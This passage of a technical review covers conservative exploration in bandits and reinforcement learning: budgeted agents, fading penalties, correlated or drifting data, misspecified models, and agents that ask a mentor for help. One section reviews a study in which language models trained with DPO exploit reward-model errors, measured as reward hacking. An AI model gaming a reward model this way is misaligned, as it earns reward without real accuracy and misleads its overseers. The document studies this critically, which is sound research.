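The theorem for OTO covers both kinds of regret. Let Δᵢ be the amount by which arm i falls short of the best arm and mᵢ its stored count. With a probability of at least 1 − 2Tδ, which is 95% in the example, the regret against the logging policy is at most

T(1 + α)β,

or T(1 + 2α)β if the horizon is unknown. The regret against the best arm is at most

Σ Δᵢ × max(4 ln(K/δ)/Δᵢ² − mᵢ, 0) + 12K ln(K/δ)/(αβ) + K.

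The sum resembles the regret bound for UCB alone, and the term after it is the extra regret due to the budget. A larger α gives the agent a larger budget, so it behaves more like UCB. This reduces the extra regret against the best arm but weakens the guarantee against the logging policy. At α = 0, the agent follows LCB. Values of α between 0.1 and 1 worked best in the experiments.

These bounds show how regret scales, but they guarantee little in a short deployment. In the example, the bound against the logging policy is 53 units over 250 rounds. The extra regret the bound allows for the budget is about 6,700 units, far more than the agent could lose in that time. The constants are also approximate, since the proof uses confidence bounds twice as wide as those in the algorithm's definition.

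The theorem is stated for every round, but when the horizon is known, the proof covers only the last one. In earlier rounds, the same argument allows an extra loss of αβ for each remaining round, because the agent has already drawn on the loss allowed for those rounds. An operator who might end the deployment early would be safer with the version for an unknown horizon. That version never assumes a horizon longer than twice the number of rounds already played, so its guarantee holds in every round.

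### Conservative bandits

The idea of a budget comes from *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016), which considers a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. Earlier work had imposed that condition only at one fixed time in the future. The condition usually requires the agent's total expected reward after t rounds to be at least (1 − α) × t × the baseline's average reward, for every t. If α is 0.1 and the baseline averages 0.5 per round, the agent's total expected reward after 100 rounds must be at least 45.

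*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) applies the condition to arms whose rewards are linear in known features. It first assumes that the agent knows what the baseline earns, and later drops this assumption. OTO has to estimate its benchmark from stored data. Sentenac and colleagues set the benchmark low so that the agent can start exploring sooner.

Safe exploration earns somewhat less reward. In the simulations of *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), plain UCB fell below the permitted level in some rounds. Algorithms that had to meet that level in every round did so, but they had higher regret. Another version, which had to meet it only at set checkpoints, fell below it between checkpoints. OTO with a known horizon is like that version with a single checkpoint at the end.

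The condition is harder to enforce in an MDP, where actions affect later states. According to *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), going back to the baseline policy may not rebuild the budget right away. The paper also rules out the strictest version, in which the agent's actual rewards never fall behind those the baseline would have collected.

### Tests of OTO

Sentenac and colleagues simulated 20 arms, ten with 200 stored observations each and ten with none. When the unobserved arms were all worse, LCB had the lowest regret. When one of the unobserved arms was the best, LCB still beat UCB over 200 rounds, but UCB did far better over 2,000. OTO's regret generally fell between the two. In the 2,000-round run, OTO always followed UCB when the horizon was known. When the horizon was unknown, it incurred some extra regret because it returned to LCB whenever the assumed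 horizon was short.

A more realistic test used records of mobile advertisements, and each arm was a model that predicts clicks. One model chose advertisements for 30,000 simulated page views, and the researchers trained six new models on the resulting log. On held-out entries from that log, all six had lower prediction errors than the first model (0.566 to 0.579, against 0.666). On an unbiased sample, all six had higher errors (0.640 to 1.063, against 0.394), because the log contained only advertisements that the first model had picked.

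In one setting, the researchers added a model that was truly better than the one already running. In the other, the running model was the best available. They ran each setting 200 times for 3,000 rounds and 200 times for 300,000 rounds. With α at 0.3 or 1, OTO came close to the better of LCB and UCB in all four cases. The model that looked best on the stored log earned less than the agents that kept learning. These tests use fixed reward probabilities, so they don't show how OTO would do if users' behaviour changed.

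### Relaxing conservatism in neural networks

Agents that use neural networks rarely have bounds reliable enough to compute such a budget. In conservative Q-learning, for instance, a designer sets the penalty weight. If the penalty pushes the agent's value estimates far below what the actions really earn, a new action that earns a modest reward can look better than good behaviour the agent has already learned.

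Calibrated Q-learning (Nakamoto et al., 2023) was an early remedy. It stops the extra penalty from lowering an action's value once that value is below the value of a reference policy, which the agent can estimate from recorded returns. If the reference policy earns 10 from some state, the penalty can push an action's value down from 12 to 10 but no further. The agent therefore starts live learning with values on a realistic scale.

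In more recent experiments in *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents trained with conservative Q-learning on four simulated robot tasks. They varied, one at a time, whether an agent kept training on the old data and whether it kept the conservative penalty, which often change together when an agent starts interacting live.

Without the old data, performance usually fell sharply at the start of live learning, except on a door-opening task where the agent was already having little success. When neither version used old data, removing the penalty left final performance the same or better on all four tasks. So the old data had kept the agent stable, and the penalty had limited how far it could improve.

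Some organizations can't keep the old data, for privacy or storage reasons, so ANCHOR stabilizes the agent in another way. It penalizes the live policy for departing from a frozen copy of the pretrained one, as measured by the KL divergence. The weight of this penalty after t steps is

β₀ × max(1 − t/T_KL, 0),

which falls in a straight line to zero at step T_KL. The designer sets T_KL between 40,000 and 160,000 steps, out of 400,000 in all. The conservative penalty on values doesn't fade gradually. Its weight drops at once from 5 to 1 on two of the six test tasks, and to zero on the other four.

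The table gives success rates averaged over those six tasks, with no method using the old data. The early drop is the fall from the starting rate to the lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps.

| Method | Start | Early drop (percentage points) | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 45.7% | 11.7 | 95.7% |
| WSRL (no penalty after a short warm-up) | 45.0% | 36.7 | 84.2% |
| Calibrated Q-learning | 44.3% | 34.5 | 69.2% |
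| Conservative Q-learning | 41.3% | 38.5 | 61.7% |

On one kitchen task, the agent using calibrated Q-learning started with a success rate of 68%, fell to zero and ended at 70%. ANCHOR started at 70%, fell 6 points and ended at 100%. However, Cho and colleagues tuned ANCHOR's settings for performance on each task, while the other methods mostly kept standard settings. That tuning may explain part of the gap.

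Further tests support a temporary anchor. Keeping the anchor at full strength prevented the early collapse but could limit later improvement, and the collapse returned without it. Slowing only the changes in the value estimates didn't prevent the collapse, so changes in the policy itself seem to matter.

Cho and colleagues also bound the total regret of an agent that keeps the anchor for T₁ steps. The bound is

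T₁ × Δ + C × Σ√δₜ + regret after the anchor is gone.

Δ is the amount by which the pretrained policy falls short of the best one, δₜ limits how far the live policy may depart from the pretrained policy at step t, and C depends on the problem. Like LCB's regret, the first term grows with every round the agent spends near an inferior policy. The assumptions are too strong for the result to guarantee anything about real networks, but it explains why an agent should stay anchored to a poor pretrained policy only briefly.

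Because the schedule depends only on elapsed time, the designer has to guess how soon live learning will become reliable. Removing conservatism doesn't always help. In a larger maze where rewards are rare, ANCHOR performed worse at the end than at the start, and calibrated Q-learning, which keeps more of the penalty, was the only method to improve meaningfully.

### When the live task differs from the data

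In these experiments, the task stayed the same after the agent began live interaction. If the task changes, the agent's earlier confidence may no longer be justified. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that a less pessimistic starting policy can do better in that case.

The study trained policies inside a learned model of the environment. From each set of policies, it picked an optimistic one, with a high predicted return, and a pessimistic one, which kept to states and actions where the model's uncertainty was low. It picked both before any interaction with the live task, then trained each on that task for 100,000 steps using the same procedure.

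Some agents returned to the task that had produced the data. Others faced a version of that task with stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and altered rewards. Scores are on a scale where 0 matches random play and 100 matches an expert.

| Robot and data | Same task: optimistic | Same task: pessimistic | New task: optimistic | New task: pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 48.4 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 12.8 |
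| HalfCheetah, mixed quality | 56.2 | 85.9 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| Hopper, random policy | 45.7 | 100.6 | 74.2 | 31.6 |
| Hopper, mixed quality | 78.6 | 102.2 | 86.5 | 37.7 |
| Average | 57.2 | 86.2 | 68.2 | 33.8 |

The pessimistic policy won all four comparisons on the same task and lost all four on the new one, probably because a policy trained to stay where the old model was confident explores too little once that model is out of date. The paper gives no error bars for these scores, and one of the differences is only 1.5 points. Oddly, the optimistic policies scored higher on average on the new task than on the original, although the new task was meant to be harder. The reversal is a reason to check how far a live task differs from the data, but weak evidence for the size of the effect.

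The result also doesn't mean that unfamiliar conditions always call for boldness, because a simulated robot can fall over without lasting harm.

The study's own method, HiP3, avoids committing to one level of pessimism by training a pool of policies. It keeps the five that do best in a trial on the live task, and at each step chooses among them with a version of the UCB rule that takes the current state into account. It then continues training the chosen policy. Over 12 datasets, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on the same tasks and 77.3 on the new ones, compared with 65.7 and 44.3 for calibrated Q-learning.

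The initial trial gives HiP3 an advantage because the 100,000 training steps don't include the trial's own steps, which can total 50,000 (100 policies with up to 500 steps each). Ranking the policies from stored data instead lowered the average on four of the new tasks only slightly, from 82.1 to 78.4, so the trial doesn't explain most of the difference. HiP3 still got worse before it improved, and in 24 runs it took a median of 12,000 steps, and at most 38,000, to return to its starting performance.

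### Conservative preference training and reward hacking

Developers of language models make a similar handover when they train a model on stored human preferences and then let it improve against a reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model that stays close to its original behaviour in the offline stage is more likely to exploit the reward model's mistakes later, contrary to a common argument that it would be less likely to.

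The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train three versions of Qwen3-14B, an open language model. DPO makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, and a constant β sets how strongly it holds the model to its original behaviour. The researchers trained each version with a different β, then trained it further on school mathematics problems, using the average score from three smaller reward models as the reward. During this second stage, they tracked how often its answers were correct.

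They measured reward hacking as the gap between the reward models' score and the true accuracy, after dividing each by its starting value. They then summed the gap over the run, counting only periods when it was positive.

| β | Total positive gap | Average disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The most conservative version's total is 4.7 times that of the least conservative one. Both columns rise with β, so each has a rank correlation of 1.0 with β.

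With three settings, that correlation shows very little. Three numbers can come in six orders, so a perfect increase happens by chance one time in six, or about 17%. The paper reports a p-value below 0.05, which a rank test on three points can't produce. It gives a single total for each setting with no error bars, so readers can't tell how much the totals would vary between runs. The paper recommends a β of about 1.08 based on a curve with three adjustable constants that passes exactly through the three totals. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this perfect fit is not evidence for the shape of the curve.

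The measure is also fragile. The gap was negative for most of the run, meaning that accuracy had risen more than the reward models' score, relative to where each began. For the lowest β it reached about −3 million, which suggests that the calculation divided by a starting accuracy close to zero. The total ignores all these negative values.

The live stage had its own penalty for moving away from the DPO-trained model, and that penalty also grew with β. The differences could therefore come from the live stage, the offline stage or both.

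The proposed explanation is that a high β makes the model's answers less varied, which leads it towards the reward models' blind spots. But the variety, measured as entropy, was almost the same at all three settings (0.81 to 0.82). The paper's proof also shows that entropy rises with β, although the proposition it is meant to support is that entropy falls.

The possibility is still worth testing properly, because staying close to old behaviour and allowing for errors in the reward model are different kinds of caution. In the live stage, the agents maximized the average of the three reward models' scores, with no penalty when the models disagreed. A better experiment would hold the live penalty constant, repeat each run several times and try more values of β. The paper suggests at least five to eight values, spread over a hundredfold range.

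## When caution falls faster than error

A penalty that shrinks as 1/√n matches the agent's error only if the error shrinks at the same rate. Often the error falls more slowly, stops falling or even grows, while the penalty keeps falling as the count n rises. Repeated checking and adaptive sampling can also make bounds fail. Confidence sequences allow for both, but other causes need different fixes.

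### Observations that repeat one another

A robot that records its speed 50 times a second collects 3,000 readings a minute, but each is almost the same as the one before. Statisticians call the correlation between successive observations the autocorrelation, ρ. In the simplest pattern, known as first-order, observations k steps apart have a correlation of ρᵏ. For large n, the variance of their average is then

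(σ²/n) × (1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + 2ρ³ + …) = (σ²/n) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

The average is as accurate as an average of n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent observations. This number is the effective sample size. The table shows what happens when an agent uses n instead. The last column gives the chance that the agent's supposed 95% lower bound exceeds the true mean, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Autocorrelation | Effective sample size of 100,000 observations | Penalty too small by a factor of | Bound too high |
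|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 33,333 | 1.7 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 5,263 | 4.4 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 503 | 14 | 45% |
| 0.999 | 50 | 45 | 49% |

The penalty still shrinks at the right rate, so a plot of it against n would look correct.

Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's Lemma for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning*, prove a version of Hoeffding's inequality with the same factor. It applies to any Markov chain that has settled into its long-run distribution. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how slowly the chain forgets where it was, and for rewards between 0 and 1 the penalty becomes

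√( (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) × ln(1/δ)/(2n) ).

In the worked example, 1,000 trials gave option B a lower bound of 0.66. If λ were 0.99, those trials would be worth about five independent ones and the bound would be 0.15.

Correlation between successive states doesn't always matter. In a true MDP, the next state after each visit to a state and action is a fresh random draw, so n(s,a) is the right count for estimating transition probabilities even if the visits come in long runs. Correlation does matter when the agent's description of the state leaves out something relevant. A delivery robot that doesn't record the weather might cross the same junction 200 times on one dry afternoon, and those crossings are poor evidence about the junction in the rain.

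The obvious fix is to use the effective sample size in the formula, but the agent must first estimate ρ. With 1,000 observations and a true ρ of 0.99, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.0045. The factor (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) is 137 when ρ is estimated one standard error too low and 363 when it is estimated one standard error too high. Estimates from short records also tend to be too low, which makes the penalty too small. If the task consists of episodes that start afresh, it is safer to average the rewards within each episode and use the number of episodes as the sample size.

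### Bias that more data do not remove

As Bastani and colleagues showed, a model of the wrong form stays biased however much data it gets. Suppose that such a bias has size b and that single observations have a standard deviation of σ. The typical error of the estimate is then √(b² + σ²/n), and a penalty of c/√n is smaller than this once

n > (c² − σ²)/b².

For c = 2, σ = 1 and b = 0.05, that happens at 1,200 observations. The last column of the next table applies only when the bias makes the estimate too high.

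| Observations | Typical error | Penalty | Bound too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.112 | 0.200 | 7% |
| 1,200 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 100% |

The agent is safest here when it has little data. A bias twice as large would bring the crossing forward to 300 observations.

A Bayesian agent has the same weakness, because its posterior narrows whether or not any of its hypotheses is true. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, study how severe this problem can be. A longer first version under the same title, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), includes a simple case in which an agent thinks that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal prior probability, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 4, and each tail divides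 them by 4. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. A fair coin gives at least 55 heads in 100 tosses 18% of the time. An agent that valued a bet on heads at the 5th percentile of its posterior would then value it at 0.8, with no margin for error.

In this example, letting the rate take any value from 0.2 to 0.8 solves the problem. The main experiment has no such easy fix. In that experiment, the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of four inputs, plus noise, except that for about half of the data points, chosen by coin toss, the inputs and outcome are all exactly zero. The agent starts with a prior over regressions that use up to 50 inputs. Its model contains the true relationship between inputs and outcome, but it treats the noise as equally large everywhere.

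The posterior came to favour regressions with far too many inputs, even though the points at zero lie exactly on the true line. Until 100 observations, the squared error was about three times the best achievable. It was also larger than the posterior predicted, so the agent was overconfident. The same method did very well when the noise really was uniform.

This happens because the posterior mixes many wrong regressions that agree closely at zero and disagree elsewhere. The mixture therefore predicts the zero points with great confidence. Under Bayes' rule, the score it gains there makes up for its poor predictions at the other points.

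The posterior eventually recovered, but it needed much more data with 100 possible inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with unlimited inputs, though they don't prove this. They chose the example to be difficult, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

Their remedy is to learn more slowly. The tempered posterior is

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η,

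where η is between 0 and 1. Standard Bayesian updating has η = 1. For a normal model with known variance, tempering is the same as counting n observations as ηn, so η = 0.4 makes the posterior 1.6 times as wide when the prior is weak.

A method called SafeBayes chooses η from the data. For each candidate η, it goes through the observations in order and predicts each one from those before it. It then keeps the η with the smallest total loss. The loss is an average over the individual regressions in the posterior, so a mixture can't score well if its members predict badly. Choosing η by the mixture's own score, as a standard Bayesian method would, failed. In an example with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as much data as it did with a correct model, as one would expect when half of the points carry almost no information.

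Tempering by a fixed amount doesn't correct every bias. In the table above, η = 0.4 would only delay the crossing from 1,200 observations to 3,600. For the fair coin, η = 0.1 would reduce the odds after 55 heads in 100 tosses to 4 to 1. But a lead of 100 heads, which is ordinary in 10,000 tosses, would bring the odds back to a million to one. Grünwald and van Ommen confirm in their supplementary material that neither tempering nor SafeBayes can handle some kinds of wrong model.

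### Experience in the wrong places

Some schedules, such as ANCHOR's, reduce caution according to the total number of steps the agent has taken. Suppose an agent takes a million steps in an environment with 100 states, and the penalty for a state visited n times should be 1/√n. If the designer assumes the agent has visited every state equally often, or 10,000 times each, the penalty is 0.01 everywhere. But a state the agent has visited only four times should have a penalty of 0.5.

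The average error can be small even when the error in a rare state is large. Suppose the error is 0.01 in familiar states and 0.5 in one rare state, which makes up 0.1% of the data. The average error over the data is then 0.0105. If a new policy spends 20% of its time in the rare state, its average error is 0.108, about ten times larger. A policy that looks unusually good is quite likely to be one that visits the rare state more often, because the errors there are large enough to make it look good by chance.

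Local counts fix the problem and add no extra caution when coverage is even, because every state then has the 10,000 visits the designer assumed. An agent that uses neural networks needs a substitute for these counts, such as a pseudo-count, which may have errors of its own.

### When the environment changes

When conditions change, old observations that the agent still counts can become misleading. Suppose an option's average reward falls by 0.0001 per round and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. An average over the last W rounds is too high by about 0.0001 × W/2, because its data are W/2 rounds old on average. Its standard error is 0.5/√W. With W = 2,000, the estimate is about 0.1 too high, but a penalty of two standard errors subtracts only 0.022.

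A sliding window keeps only the most recent W rounds of data. The sum of the lag and the standard error is smallest when W is (0.5/0.0001)^(2/3), or about 290 rounds, which gives a lag of 0.015 and a standard error of 0.029. The penalty has to cover both, so it can't shrink any further while the drift continues.

Another option is to discount, so that an observation's weight shrinks by a factor w each round. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) analyses both methods for UCB and proves that they are close to the best possible when rewards change abruptly. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) sets w to

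1 − ¼√(number of changes/number of rounds)

for rewards between 0 and 1. If the agent tries an option in every round, its discounted average is never more accurate than one of (1 + w)/(1 − w) independent observations. The next table gives this limit for the three cases in that paper's simulations, with the smallest Hoeffding penalty it allows at 95% confidence.

| Changes | Rounds | w | Largest effective sample size | Smallest penalty |
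|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 0.950 | 39 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.965 | 56 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 0.984 | 125 | 0.11 |

The window and discounting both did much better than unmodified UCB on the changing problems covered by *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015), and the window did slightly better of the two.

Some loss is unavoidable because the agent doesn't know when a change will come. The 2008 paper proves that any method whose regret grows only logarithmically in a fixed environment can have regret of order T/log T or more when there are changes, which is nearly a constant loss per round. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) shows that no window length gives the best possible growth in regret, even if there is at most one change. Shortening the window to drop misleading data sooner also discards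 useful data.

Methods that discard old data were designed for optimistic agents. When an option's data expire, an optimistic agent's bonus for that option rises, so it tries the option again. If the agent is pessimistic, expired data increase the penalty, so it avoids the option and never renews the data. A pessimistic agent that forgets therefore needs someone else to supply new trials, or a separate allowance for exploration.

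In an MDP, discarding old data may not be enough. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with two states and two actions in each. At any time, one action moves the agent to the other state and the other does nothing, but the actions occasionally swap effects. An unlucky agent may nearly always take the action that currently does nothing. In a window of 400 steps, it might try one action 101 times in state 1 and move once, then try the other action 99 times and never move. It would estimate that crossing takes about 101 steps, although one of the two actions would always have moved it across in a single step.

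Cheung and colleagues' agent is optimistic. It plans with the most favourable model in a set around the window's average, and they prove that in this example even the most favourable model makes crossing far too slow. Their repair is to widen the set deliberately. With N counting only visits in the window, S states, A actions and T steps in all, the L1 radius is

2√(2S ln(SAT/δ)/N) + η,

where η is now an extra width and not a learning rate. It doesn't shrink as N grows. They choose the window and η from two budgets, which limit how much the rewards and the transition probabilities can change over the whole run. For two states, two actions, a million steps and budgets of 1, the window is about 3,900 steps and η is about 0.09. Total regret then grows as T^(3/4), up to logarithms. If the budgets are unknown, a second algorithm gets the same rate by treating pairs of window and η as arms of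 a bandit and testing them in successive blocks of time.

The extra width makes Cheung and colleagues' agent bolder, because the agent can assume that crossing is easier than the data suggest, but it would make a pessimistic agent more cautious. A pessimistic agent also needs the width for a different reason. The current transition probabilities can differ from the window's average by as much as they changed within the window, and the radius has to cover that difference. In the two-state example, the actions swap completely, so only the set of all possible distributions would be safe. If the size of the changes is unknown, the agent can instead use Suilen and colleagues' intervals, which widen again when new data contradict them.

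### Harm that has not happened yet

If a failure has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p,

1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

for large n, because ln(20) is 3.0. After 100 trials without a failure, the rate could still be 3%, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3%.

A penalty based on the observed spread of rewards can miss this risk completely. Suppose an action earns 1 each time, except for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of 2,000. Its true average is about −1. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 trials contain no failure. In that case, the agent observes an average of exactly 1 and a standard deviation of zero, so the action looks perfectly reliable.

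One fix is to subtract the worst possible loss times 3/n, where n is the number of clean trials. If that loss is 2,000, the penalty after 1,000 clean trials is 2,000 × 0.003 = 6, which is enough to make the agent refuse. If the action is perfectly safe and the alternative earns 0.5, the agent needs about 12,000 clean trials before it accepts. A rule that guards against the same loss with a shorter delay would have to rely on knowledge from outside the trials.

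The 3/n rule also depends on n being the number of independent trials. If 1,000 trials provide only as much information as five independent ones, the bound on the failure rate is 45%, not 0.3%. The rule covers only the kinds of failure that the trials could have revealed, so an unprecedented event may be a reason for the agent to ask a person instead of relying on the bound.

### SHAPO: two schedules compared

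Few experiments compare a shrinking penalty with one that doesn't shrink. *SHAPO* (Sharpness-Aware Policy Optimization; Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for agents that must learn a task while causing as little harm as possible during training. The agent's policy is a neural network with parameters θ. Ordinary training repeatedly moves θ in the direction g that most increases the estimated return after a deduction for unsafe outcomes.

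SHAPO adds a pessimistic step before each update:

1. Compute g at the current parameters.
2. Find the small change ε that lowers the estimated return most, subject to ½εᵀFε ≤ δ.
3. Compute the direction of improvement again at θ + ε.
4. Return to θ and move in that new direction.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's action probabilities. The quantity ½εᵀFε approximates the KL divergence between the two policies, so δ here is a limit on how different the worse policy can be, not a probability of error.

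Suppose the policy draws actions from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent takes an action three standard deviations from the mean. With δ = 0.005, SHAPO's correction after a bad result is 30% larger than the ordinary one, and its reinforcement after a good result is 24% smaller. With δ = 0.0001, the value that most often worked best in the experiments, both differences are about 4%.

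### How δ should depend on experience

Mani and colleagues link δ to evidence through the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. After n independent observations, they treat the uncertainty about θ as a normal distribution with covariance F⁻¹/n. For small changes, the return changes by gᵀε, which is then also normal, with a standard deviation of

s = √(gᵀF⁻¹g/n).

Let z be a low percentile of the standard normal distribution, such as −1.645 for the 5th. The pessimistic case is the most likely ε for which gᵀε is no higher than zs. Since the most likely ε is the one with the smallest εᵀFε, the solution is

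ε = zs × F⁻¹g/(gᵀF⁻¹g).

Substituting this into the constraint gives

δ = ½εᵀFε = z²s²/(2gᵀF⁻¹g) = z²/(2n).

δ must therefore fall as 1/n to keep the confidence level constant. The change in estimated return is proportional to √δ, so it falls as 1/√n, like the earlier penalties.

It is hard to know n because successive steps of a simulated robot are correlated, and Mani and colleagues see no reliable way to estimate how many independent observations they are worth. The raw number of steps may grow much faster than the useful evidence, so using it as n could shrink δ to almost zero too early. They add that uncertainty may persist because the agent sees only part of its situation, because conditions change, or because it has visited too few states. For these reasons, their main method keeps δ constant.

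Caution in the statistical sense can change even when δ is constant. If n is the raw number of steps, the implied percentile keeps falling, as the table shows.

| Steps | δ for a constant 5th percentile | Percentile implied by δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00135 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.000135 | 7.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.0000135 | 0.0004% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.000000135 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴% |

Mani and colleagues consider this growing pessimism desirable because it leaves the agent free to explore at the start and protects it later. That argument is weak where early accidents matter most, since the agent knows least at the start. The tiny percentiles also depend on treating every step as independent. If the autocorrelation factor were 199, ten million steps would count as about 50,000 independent ones, and δ = 0.0001 would correspond to the 0.08th percentile. The 5th percentile would then need a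 δ of 0.000027, which is not far from the constant Mani and colleagues use.

### What the comparison found

The main experiments covered two tasks in which a robot must reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards, and two in which a simulated robot must run without falling. Mani and colleagues added SHAPO with a constant δ to several existing safe-learning algorithms and trained each version five times. Adding SHAPO improved safety, return or both in every task. They tuned δ but left the original algorithms' settings fixed, which gives SHAPO some advantage.

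The schedule comparison used PIDLag, one of those algorithms, with δ set either to a constant or to z²/(2n), where n is the total number of steps so far. Both schedules beat plain PIDLag, so the experiments don't show the harm from early decay that was the reason for avoiding it.

With a constant 5th percentile, δ falls below 0.00001, the bottom of the range searched, after about 135,000 of the ten million training steps on the hazard tasks. In the paper's tests, a very small δ made SHAPO behave like the original algorithm. The decaying schedule should therefore have had almost no effect for most of the run, which makes the result more surprising than it looks. Perhaps pessimism matters mainly early in training, when most of the agent's accidents are still to come.

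Part of the gain could also come from SHAPO's change to how the agent trains its value estimates, which doesn't fade with δ. This change probably doesn't explain all of the gain, because on its own it raised returns but did not make exploration safer.

The choice of percentile made little difference either. On one task, the 1st and 40th percentiles both worked well, although they give values of δ that differ by a factor of 84. This makes the method easier to use, but it also makes these tasks a poor test of how fast caution should fall. A better test would record accidents late in training in states the agent had rarely visited, where a schedule that decays too early should fail.

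### What the repairs cost when the model is right

Each repair makes the agent more cautious, and the designer usually doesn't know whether the problem it guards against is present. The next table shows the disadvantage of each repair when none of these problems is present. In it, the observations are independent, the model is correct, σ is 1 and the ordinary penalty is 2/√n.

| Repair | Penalty at 10,000 observations | At 1,000,000 | Observations needed for a penalty of 0.01 |
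|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.002 | 40,000 |
| Tempering with η = 0.4 | 0.032 | 0.003 | 100,000 |
| Held-out check on a fifth of the data | 0.067 | 0.007 | 450,000 |
| Effective count of n/199 | 0.282 | 0.028 | 8 million |
| Fixed floor: 0.05 added | 0.070 | 0.052 | never |
| Window of 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.063 | never |

Tempering has the smallest drawback of the methods in this table, and SafeBayes can reduce it further by choosing an η close to 1 when the model fits. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments with correct models, SafeBayes was only slightly worse than standard Bayes in one set and better in another, where the true coefficients were much smaller than the prior suggested. SafeBayes takes more computing because it needs a new posterior after every observation for each η it tries, and their main experiments tried 25 values.

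Using an effective count can make the agent much more cautious than it needs to be if its observations aren't correlated, but the penalty still goes to zero. The agent can also easily check for correlation by measuring the autocorrelation in its own data. If it divided the count by 199 when the data were independent, it could detect the mistake after a few thousand observations.

A fixed floor on the penalty never shrinks, so the agent may never act on a real advantage smaller than the floor. The floor can also fail to help, because adding 0.05 to the penalty on every option doesn't change their order. It matters only when it differs between options, or when the agent compares its estimate with something outside the model, such as a safety threshold or a fallback of known value. In an MDP, a floor on every step can also make a policy that ends the episode early look better, because that policy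 incurs the floor fewer times. At γ = 0.99, a floor of 0.05 per step adds up to 5 over a long run.

With a held-out check, the agent measures its model's bias instead of relying on the designer's guess. It fits the model to 80% of the data and measures the average error on the rest. It then adds that error to the penalty, plus two standard errors because the measurement is uncertain. If the model is right, the measured bias is close to zero and the whole penalty shrinks as 1/√n. If the model has a bias of 0.05, the penalty levels off near 0.05. With little data, this method loses about as much performance as the fixed floor, and with a lot of data it loses far less.

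The check works only if the held-out data resemble what the agent will meet. When data are correlated, the agent has to hold out whole episodes, because a reading taken a fiftieth of a second after a training example is too similar to it to be much of a test. Held-out data from the same log also have the same gaps in coverage, which is why they gave misleading results in Sentenac and colleagues' advertising experiment.

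## Asking a human for help less often

The 3/n rule for failure-free trials assumes that someone can run the trials. If one failure would be irreversible, the agent can't safely run them itself.

### Why trial alone fails

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) describes an environment where an agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a state where it earns 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. A second environment is the same but with the two actions swapped. Before its first action, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in, so every learning rule does badly in at least one of them. A penalty for uncertainty doesn't help, because the agent knows equally little about both actions.

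Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that someone resets it after each episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such settings eventually enter every trap they encounter. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in any computable environment. They prove that, under an assumption about the true environment, such an agent ends up "destroyed" or "incapacitated" with probability 1.

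The missing evidence can come from a mentor, which is a person or trusted program that chooses an action when the agent asks. The mentor must avoid the dangers when choosing, but doesn't have to list them or recognize every dangerous plan. A mentor's time is limited, so the agent needs a schedule for asking less often.

### Cohen and Hutter's agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealized agent with such a schedule. The agent starts with a countable list of world-models, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. A world-model predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history, so the environment need not be an MDP. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent scales values to the same range.

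At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Rank the world-models by posterior weight and take them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β.
2. Find the plan with the highest worst-case value over these models. Call that value Y.
3. Draw one world-model at random from the posterior, and one model of the mentor from a separate posterior over how the mentor behaves. Let X be the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
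4. Draw a positive random number Z. Ask the mentor to act if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero. Otherwise, take the plan's next action.

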